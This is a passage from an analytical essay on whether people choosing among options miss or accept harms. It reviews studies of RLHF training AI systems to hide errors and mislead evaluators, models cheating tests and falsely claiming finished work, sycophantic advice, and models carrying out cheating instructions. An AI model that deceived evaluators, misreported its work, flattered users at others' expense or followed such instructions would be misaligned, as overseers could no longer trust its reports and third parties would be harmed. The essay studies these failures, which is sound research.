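3. Vary its size while keeping the other attributes fixed.
4. See whether her choices move, compared with choices made without the display.
5. Ask for her reasons.

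Economists did much of this in a supermarket. Most American shops leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, the economists added tags to about 750 products in a Northern California store, showing the price before tax and the total including the 7.375% sales tax. The original price tags stayed in place. The chain's managers expected to lose sales, so they limited the experiment to product groups that were not top sellers, and the economists chose cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

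They first checked that people understood the new tags. They showed a class of undergraduates a photograph of products on a shelf and asked them to choose two and write down the total bill. Only 18% came within 25 cents of the right answer with the ordinary tags, compared with 75% with the new ones.

During the experiment, sales of the tagged products fell by an average of 1.30 units a week per category, while sales of similar products without new tags in the same store rose by 0.84, a relative fall of 2.14 units. In two comparison stores with no new tags, sales of the first group of products rose by 0.06 units relative to the second. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 2.20 units on a base of 29, a fall of 7.6%.

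Chetty and colleagues estimated that a 1% price increase cuts sales of these products by 1.59%, so a price increase as large as the tax would cut sales by about 11.7%. Showing shoppers the tax reduced sales by 7.6%, which implies that they had already been responding to only about 35% of it. This fraction corresponds to *a*. Without the experiment, nobody could have known from sales whether shoppers overlooked the tax or minded it less than other costs.

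In a separate survey, the typical shopper knew whether sales tax applied to seven out of eight products. Most shoppers knew about the tax but did not think about it when choosing. A selector can therefore fail to notice an attribute at the moment of choice even if they could correctly answer a question about it.

The store data have two weaknesses. When the economists repeated the analysis 4,725 times with other products, weeks and stores, about 7% of the repeats showed a fall in quantity at least as large as the real one. They also could not rule out that the 750 new tags put shoppers off the aisle. Their study of beer addresses this. Between 1970 and 2003, American states changed two kinds of tax on alcohol many times. One was included in the posted price, and the other, sales tax, was not. A 1% price increase from the first tax cut beer consumption by 0.87%, while a similar increase from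 sales tax cut it by only 0.20%. The difference was still there after three years, so it was not a brief reaction to something new. This comparison also comes close to the third step, since the size of each tax varied.

The factory manager's case would need a similar design. She could see pairs of coatings that match in cost and durability but differ in how many households the runoff makes ill, from one to a hundred. If she cares only slightly, a single comparison with a small harm might not reveal it. Her answers and choices together would narrow down the problem:

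| Does she understand the harm? | What do her choices do as the harm grows? | What reason does she give? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | They move towards cleaner coatings | She had not realized | Unperceived before the display |
| Yes | They stay the same | It is not her concern | Unvalued |
| Yes | They move only when the harm is very large | Other things matter more | Valued, with a low weight |
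| No | They stay the same | Any | Still unknown |

The reasons a manager gives cannot settle the question without the other steps. The Sydney drivers' accounts of what they had ignored often did not match their choices, and a manager has a further motive to say she did not know. But if she explains that a coating looked suspiciously clean and she doubted the figures, her answer shows that the display failed to convince her, even though her choices alone would have made her look indifferent.

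### Two ways the test gives the wrong answer

The first error occurs when the selector does not take in information she is shown. Her choices stay the same, and the observer concludes that she does not care. Even when the price tag showed the total including tax, a quarter of the undergraduates did not get the bill right. If one of those students had bought the same deodorant as before, the observer would have learned little about what she valued.

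A good check makes the selector use the information, as the students had to when they added up a bill. The manager could rank three coatings by how many households they harm, or estimate what recoating the tanks would cost. Reading a figure aloud would be much weaker evidence that she understood it. The check should also match the conditions of the real choice. Chetty and colleagues tested students using a photograph, rather than shoppers in a hurry, and a manager who understands one report may stop taking in the figures by the fiftieth.

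The opposite error occurs when showing the selector an attribute changes what she values. Her choices change, and the observer wrongly concludes that she had cared about the attribute all along. For example, a photograph of a sick child on the front of the report might create a concern that the manager did not have before. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that something as trivial as the order of questions can shift people's reports of their own values. They also describe a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after the researchers argued for one side.

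An observer can test for this effect by presenting the same facts in several plain formats and orders. If the choices change, some of the effect comes from the presentation. A control label of the same size that reports something trivial would show how much of the effect is a reaction to labels in general. In the supermarket, tags that repeated the ordinary price without the tax could have served as this control. Repeating the choice a few weeks later would show whether the concern lasts.

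These checks can show that presentation matters, but not which presentation brings out what the selector really values. Chetty and colleagues settle this by assuming that people choose what is best for them when prices are fully visible. That assumption is easy to accept for the price of deodorant but harder to apply to the runoff, because a table of illness rates and a visit to the village might lead the same manager to different choices, even if she understood both perfectly.

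## What shows that selectors miss attributes they care about?

The clearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers asked people to rate the attribute directly or paid them more for choosing correctly, rather than relying on choices alone.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human evaluators choose between two of the model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this training produces when the evaluators see only part of what the AI system did.

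In Lang and colleagues' model, the AI system sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only some of it, such as the text on a screen. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the option that is better on average under that belief. She knows what she wants and weighs it sensibly, so the problem is what she cannot see. Lang and colleagues show that the system that does best in training is the one whose behaviour looks best to her, which may not be the one that serves her best.

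Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the computer discards them. When no error appears, the evaluator does not know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. If she gives it the benefit of the doubt, training rewards hiding errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant's work looks better than it is. In another version, the assistant clutters the screen with needlessly long logs. They call this *overjustification*, giving up some real value to make a good impression.

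Some invented numbers show how both arise. A working installation is worth 6 points to the evaluator, a failed one −5 and an untouched computer 0. The first installation fails 60% of the time, and she takes a blank screen to mean that the assistant did nothing. The second always works, but if the log is short, she thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing happened. A full log convinces her that it worked, but reading it lowers her payoff by a point.

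| What the assistant does | Real value to her | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Risky installation: does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Risky installation: tries and shows any error | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Risky installation: tries and hides any error | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Reliable installation: shows a short log | 6 | 3 |
| Reliable installation: shows a full log | 5 | 5 |

For each installation, training favours the behaviour with the highest number in the last column. The assistant therefore attempts the risky installation and hides its errors, although the evaluator would be better off if it did nothing. It shows the full log for the reliable installation, which leaves her one point worse off.

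Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a system worse than the best possible one, the system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. How much better a system looks than it is equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The trained system looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained system. She must therefore overestimate it more than the best one (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

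The result depends on the evaluator not knowing the assistant's habits. An evaluator who knew that it always hid its errors would read a blank screen as a failure. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic. Still, the theorem describes only what training favours when evaluators miss things, and finding out how much they miss takes experiments with people.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

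In an earlier study, experts in language technology rated research ideas written by people and by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and preferred the AI system's ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were any good in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one idea at random, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts, some of whom had also reviewed ideas in the earlier study, reviewed the papers and code without knowing who or what had come up with the ideas.

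| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores also fell significantly more. The final difference is less certain because it is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

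The first reviewers cared whether the ideas would work, since they had to score expected effectiveness. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". They could not see the results because nobody had run the experiments, and some assumed the ideas would work. The later reviewers almost always discussed the results, and a weak improvement over a basic method often led to a low score.

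Other weaknesses were at least partly visible in the proposals. The later reviewers criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs, all of which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Seeing the finished experiments seems to have prompted these criticisms. A selector may need to see a proposal carried out before she notices a flaw that was already in the plan.

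Some of the drop reflects changes to the proposals. Six AI ideas had called for human experts or native speakers to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had liked the plan to use native speakers, and after the change another complained that there was no human check. But when Si and colleagues excluded these six ideas, the remaining AI ideas still dropped significantly more than the human ones.

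Only some reviewers took part in both rounds, and the comparison uses each idea's average score, so it does not show whether any individual reviewer changed their mind. Ratings of ideas are also unstable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of the overall scores was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement, and one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change could safely be called real. The before-and-after scores of any one idea are therefore weak evidence. Random noise is a poor explanation for the average results, though, because it would not lower the AI ideas' overall scores by almost 2 points and the human ideas' by only 0.6.

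Si and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between ideas, but their data suggest that choosing by early scores would often work poorly. In most cases, the early scores were only weakly correlated with the later ones. If the correlation were 0.2, then under the simple model of picking the best of *n*, the idea with the best early score out of 100 would end up only about half a standard deviation above average. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the idea that seemed most exciting at first would tend to end up less exciting than average.

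A selector can also miss an attribute of the whole pool. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares ideas that people and language models developed from the same earlier research, and finds that the models' ideas cover a much narrower range. The models tend to combine a prominent technical concept with something closely related, while people more often make a specific change, such as replacing a fragile component. Each of the models' ideas can look reasonable, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may not notice how similar they are. Somebody who needs one workable idea may not mind the similarity, but an agency that funds a whole field probably would.

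### Evaluators with a financial reason to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for correct judgments. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a language model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. They earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how sure they were.

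The researchers compared each model's output before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they based one version of the training on ratings of similar answers and another on people's general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and training | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
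| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any better at the tasks. The evaluators apparently kept trying, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

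In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tend to write. Wen and colleagues had trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

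Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, and in nearly nine out of ten cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The *reward model*, which stands in for human evaluators during training, did not receive the passage at all. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and training could not reward it for doing so, so persuasion was the obvious way to score well.

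Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose to about 70% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern, in which the training score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

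The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They said they had limited the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check long articles either. They also said many companies may still have to shorten texts during training.

This dispute is mainly about what causes a model to become misleading. Whatever the cause, people with a financial reason to reject the model's wrong answers accepted them more often after the training. Even before it, they accepted between 30% and 47% of them. The study is therefore good evidence that selectors can miss an attribute they want, but much weaker evidence that standard training makes them miss it more often.

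### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked why it was better. Four times per participant, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

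Wu used language models to sort the participants' explanations by which response they seemed to describe, then checked the sorting by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| The response on the page was not the one they had selected | 9.0% | Noticed the swap |
| Reasons that fit the response they had selected | 34.5% | Had a preference, and either missed the swap or did not mention it |
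| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% | Missed the swap, or had little preference to begin with |
| Vague praise | 35.5% | Unknown |

The people in the second row are the most likely to have missed something they cared about. A person who saw no difference between the responses would have no reason to describe the advantages of one that was no longer on the page. But some of them may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Nine participants never objected to a swap during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

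In the third row, one participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The swapped response claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Accuracy mattered to this participant by their own account, so they seem to have missed the error in this case.

Other participants may not have cared much which response won. Their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, and guessing would match 50%. Wu chose pairs that differed in wording, but did not select them for a clear difference in quality. Differences in taste could also explain the low agreement. Wu found that several AI models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak, and the same may be true of people.

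For these reasons, the 91% does not measure how often people miss attributes they value. Wu argues that the reason a swap goes unreported makes no difference to training, because a rater who notices it and says nothing leaves the same wrong label as one who never notices. Wu is right about the label, but a developer who wants better labels needs to know the reason. Showing both responses side by side would help a rater who missed the swap but do little for one who found the responses equally good. Asking participants to choose again with both responses in view, for pairs with large and small differences in quality, would help to separate these cases.

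### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the problem to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Some researchers hope AI agents will do much of the work on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help estimate how likely the next one is to be *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and people would decide whether to trust the estimate. They want it to be accurate, because a wrong one could lead them to release a dangerous system. The paper argues that people could accept a badly wrong estimate even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

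One argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test on a weak, safe model reveals about a powerful one. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the agents will learn to avoid errors that people notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test to the model. They could also produce more research than reviewers can read carefully, or use arguments that no person can follow.

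Reviewers could reach the wrong conclusion even if each piece of research were sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Reviewers who do not notice the shared assumption will be far too confident. AI agents with the same training data and internal settings may share more assumptions than human researchers do.

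Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But the researchers acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch, so these figures do not show that reviewers miss them.

A good reply can start from other points they concede. Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss, and science has progressed because later work exposes many of them. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and new theory forced them to give it up. Reviewers may also find it easier to judge a large question if they split it into smaller ones, as some scalable oversight methods do. According to the critique of Wen and colleagues, training does not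 have to favour convincing errors, because a model that can find the right answer, and gets credit for it, may improve by being right.

This reply is strongest for errors that come to light while the systems are still weak. Bowkis and colleagues answer that an overly optimistic safety estimate could lead people to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. In the corrected reading task, the reward model could also read the answer in the passage, whereas alignment researchers have no answer key for whether a future system is scheming. Splitting up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole and combine those judgments without forgetting what the parts have in common, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open problem. They propose testing reviewers and agents on finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data, where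 researchers already know the right answer and can count the undetected errors.

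## What shows that selectors accept harm to others that they can see?

To show that a selector accepts harm to others, a study needs evidence that she knew about the harm, had a less harmful option and would not suffer the harm herself. Reviewers who approve a flawed safety study without noticing the error do not meet the first condition, and they would presumably have rejected it if they had noticed. Few studies of selectors establish all three conditions, and they differ mainly in how much the selector knew.

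### Recruiters and lenders who received a warning

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. To test whether such oversight works, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

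The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also played a game in which they decided how much to repay after a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, grew to 300 units. The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

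Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group had advice from the fair AI, another from the generic AI, and a third had no advice. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Recruiters earned money for each correct sum, and lenders kept whatever the borrower had repaid. A hired applicant also earned a wage of 100 units, so a biased choice could cost a real person money.

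The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed users how much weight it gave to each characteristic. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In a typical comparison, the screen could show two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female".

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic advice than the fair advice. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever version they had. The advice still affected who benefited:

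| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Some of these findings suggest that the professionals noticed the unfairness and gave it little weight. Before seeing any applicants, German professionals said they preferred German applicants and Italian professionals said they preferred Italian ones. These preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI advice as without it. A lender may favour Germans because he thinks they repay more, not because he dislikes Italians, but in both cases he knows the applicant's nationality and uses it.

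The clearest evidence comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organization and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. To do that, they must have seen the conflict. Thirteen volunteers may not be typical, though, and they were describing what they do rather than making real choices.

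Other findings suggest that some professionals did not notice the unfairness or did not know what to do about it. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same project, cites a study in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. It also cites research suggesting that people who follow a biased algorithm do not necessarily feel guilty, because they see the algorithm as responsible. Such a person could recognize the harm without regarding it as their own doing.

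The professionals' similar response to both kinds of advice is only weak evidence that they were indifferent to the discrimination. The experiment had no group that received the generic advice without the warning, so we cannot tell whether the warning changed anything. The professionals also relied so little on either system that those who objected to the discrimination could not have reduced their reliance by much. And they may have expected the generic AI to be more accurate because it had more information. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI was right about 91% of the time for hiring and the fair one about 85%. If some professionals trusted the generic AI more for its accuracy and less for its bias, the two effects could have cancelled out.

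The European Commission described the project as a way to learn whether AI needs hard interventions to restrict badly intentioned use or softer ones to help well-intentioned users. The results suggest that both kinds of user exist, but don't show how many there are of each.

### Rents that a landlord approves

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who can accept or refuse each recommendation. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that it was suing the company over what it called an "Algorithmic Pricing Scheme that Harms Millions of American Renters". *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites that announcement for its claim that a rental pricing algorithm engaged in unlawful price-fixing. But the announcement establishes only what the government alleges. A settlement would not necessarily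 establish the facts either, since it can end a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. An estimate of how much extra renters paid would measure the harm, but it would not show what any landlord knew.

If the software recommends raising a flat's rent from $1,500 to $1,560 a month, the landlord cannot overlook the tenant's $60 loss, because it is also her own gain. The factory manager could have skipped the page about the runoff, but the landlord has to look at the rent to approve it.

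Her approval still does not prove that she accepts a wrong done to the tenant. She may believe that $1,560 is the going rate and that the tenant could move somewhere cheaper. If the software were also pushing up competing landlords' rents, the tenant would have nowhere cheaper to go, and the landlord might not know this. The disclosure test is whether she would refuse the increase once she was shown what the software was doing. She has a financial reason to accept it, because she can charge more when her competitors do too. Human approval gives the tenant little protection when the harm to the tenant is what makes the proposal attractive.

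### Instructions that led to cheating

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on what people ask others to do for them when dishonesty pays. In their first study, 597 participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on up to 6 cents. One group reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

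- They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is a two, report a two".
- They chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports in one set matched the rolls, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the third were all sixes.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
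|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Machine following their rules | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | About 50% |
| Machine following the dial | About 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

Many of the cheaters probably knew what they were asking the machine to do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the example sets to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the machine would do with each set was correct. Someone who chose the set with only sixes could therefore expect sixes. The dial setting "maximize profit" is more ambiguous because it does not mention lying.

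Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them take the money without spelling out the lie. In the formula *b* = *a* × *v*, the dial could lower either factor. A participant may not picture the false report at all, or may picture it and feel less responsible for it. The results don't show which of these happens, and people who prefer not to know are even harder to classify.

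The die game is a weak test of harm to others, because only the researchers lost money and nobody could take more than 60 cents from them. A later study used a tax game in which a charity lost money. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income. A 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so anyone who hid a dollar kept 35 cents that the charity would otherwise have received. The researchers told participants this beforehand. They also asked participants how much they supported the Red Cross, and the average rating was 5.7 out of 7.

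Participants who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and those who instructed a person wanted 85.0%. Some therefore knowingly kept money from a charity that participants generally liked. This is good evidence that people sometimes accept a visible loss to others. It does not show complete indifference, because on average participants gave up most of what they could have kept. Nor does it show how much they cared about the charity, since a dislike of lying would also lead them to declare income.

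Köbis and colleagues report the experiment most like choosing from a pool of proposals in their supplementary material. Participants picked an agent to report die rolls for them after seeing that agent's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Honesty therefore had a negative choice weight, at least for the people who chose this way. Clearer information would help such selectors find the agent that cheats most.

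### Advice that leaves out the other person

An AI system can also favour the person using it at the expense of someone who is not in the conversation. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

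Cheng and colleagues then studied how such replies affect people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, each person imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticized it. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either flattering or critical. The table compares the people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

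| Outcome | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Yet participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher, had more trust in the models that wrote them, and were more willing to use those models again.

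The person who misses out on an apology bears some of the harm, while the user who enjoys the reply rates it highly. Developers train models partly on such ratings, and the other person cannot give one. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could make models even more flattering.

The participants knew that the other person existed, and in the third experiment they remembered the conflict themselves. But the flattering replies were less likely than the critical ones to mention that person or consider their point of view. Participants often called the flattering replies "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who believes that an impartial adviser has found them blameless may sincerely think there is nothing to apologize for. Participants who read criticism were more willing to make amends, so the other person's feelings may have mattered to them once a reply raised the subject. They may also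 have just given in to disapproval.

These experiments are therefore better evidence that selectors miss harm to others than that they accept it. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received a neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the differences in the table combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose flattery after seeing the alternative. A better test would show users both replies and the other person's account of the dispute, then ask which adviser they wanted to consult again. If they still preferred the flattering one, lack of information would no longer be a convincing explanation.

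### When the person asking is not the patient

Unlike a person in a dispute, a baby, a pet or a parent with dementia often cannot give their own side later. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models advise people who make medical decisions for somebody else. Its benchmark, CareDistance, has 450 cases, divided equally between older people, children and animals. Each case pairs the care supported by clinical guidelines or reference works with an inferior alternative.

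One language model plays the caregiver, another advises as a doctor or vet, and a third judges the advice. The medical facts stay the same while the caregiver's stated preference and way of speaking vary. In some conversations, the caregiver asks only neutral questions, which shows how often advice gets worse just because the conversation goes on.

Mishra and colleagues tested six models on all three kinds of patient. Five of them gave appropriate advice in their first answer to a neutral question in 88.0% to 96.4% of cases, and the sixth, Qwen 3 8B, did so in 74.4%. The researchers then counted how often this appropriate advice became inappropriate within five exchanges. When the caregiver asked for the inferior option, this happened 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points more often than in the neutral conversations, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these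 cases in its first answer, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 33.9% by the fifth answer, and in 65.2% when the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties.

For 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the same inferior option. A daughter who refuses treatment for her father puts him at risk rather than herself. Overall, the preference made the models' advice worse by a similar amount whoever expressed it, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the conversations with caregivers, the models often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted.

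CareDistance measures how AI advisers behave, so it does not show whether human caregivers are indifferent. No real caregivers took part, and the researchers decided what the simulated ones would ask for. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and also found that advice got worse more often when the caregiver wanted the inferior option. Their review supports the model judge's results but is not evidence about real families. Real caregivers may also have legitimate fears or worries about cost, and may not know that the option they want is worse.

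A daughter who wants the best for her father depends on an adviser to tell her when her plan is bad. If she does not care what is best for him, an adviser who keeps objecting may be the only obstacle to the plan. Either way, the father loses protection when the advice changes to match her preference. Sometimes the advice changes but the warning remains. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary medicine to reduce a baby's stomach acid but kept its clinical objections in the reply. A parent who chose the medicine after reading those objections would be closer to accepting a harm they could see.

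### Did AI make the indifference worse?

People accepted harm to strangers long before AI, as DuPont did in its 1984 decision about PFOA. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured some applicants by gender and nationality even without AI advice. When participants in the die game wrote their instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people. In the tax game, the difference between instructions to machines and to people was about two percentage points of income. The desire to gain at someone else's expense seems to depend very little on whether a machine does the work.

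The better evidence that AI increases harm is that language models carry out instructions to cheat more often than human agents do. Köbis and colleagues paid people to act as agents. These people followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 60% of such instructions in the tax game, where cheating as much as possible meant hiding all of somebody's income, and about 95% in the die game.

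Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind today's best. Adding a clear prohibition to the instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. CareDistance tested much more recent models and still found that they often gave in to what the user wanted, although bad medical advice is a different failure from a false tax return.

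Köbis and colleagues also expect cheating to increase because machines make delegating easier, even if each person is no more dishonest than before. They have not measured this, and they mention that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation with an employee. In both the die game and the tax game, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

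The drop in honesty from 95% to 15% is harder to attribute to AI, because all the participants who used the dial were instructing a machine. A manager who tells an employee to reach a target and doesn't ask how he did it might get similar results. To separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the vague instruction, the researchers would need to give some participants a human agent who follows the same dial.

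The simple model of picking the best of *n* proposals predicts that having more proposals would also increase the harm when the selector ignores an attribute that conflicts with their score. None of these experiments varied the number of proposals to test this.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a dishonest option for a selector who prefers one. If 5% of the available agents always cheat, the chance that a pool of *n* independent agents includes at least one cheat is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for 10 agents and over 99% for 100. A selector who would never have asked anyone to cheat could then get a cheat by picking the agent with the best results.

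The tax game could test this. An AI system could write either 10 or 1,000 tax returns for each participant, who would pick one. Half the participants would see how much each return costs the Red Cross, and the other half would see only how much money it lets them keep. If the larger pool increased the charity's losses even when participants could see them, AI search would be enlarging a harm that selectors knowingly accept. The difference in losses between the two halves would show how much of the harm comes from participants not seeing it.

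## Does the line hold when people avoid knowing, or would care if they knew more?

DuPont's executives chose not to study PFOA any further, and participants in the die game who set the dial to "maximize profit" never had to specify a false report. People like these may miss a harm partly because they would rather not know about it. Other people know the facts and do nothing, but might act if they understood those facts more fully. Both groups raise doubts about whether not seeing a harm and not caring about it are separate problems. Economists have run many experiments on people who avoid knowing. The debate over whether fuller knowledge would make people care is mainly among philosophers.

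### A game with the facts one click away

The standard experiment comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant chooses between options A and B, which set the payments for the chooser and a stranger. The two play once and never learn who the other was.

| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests agree |
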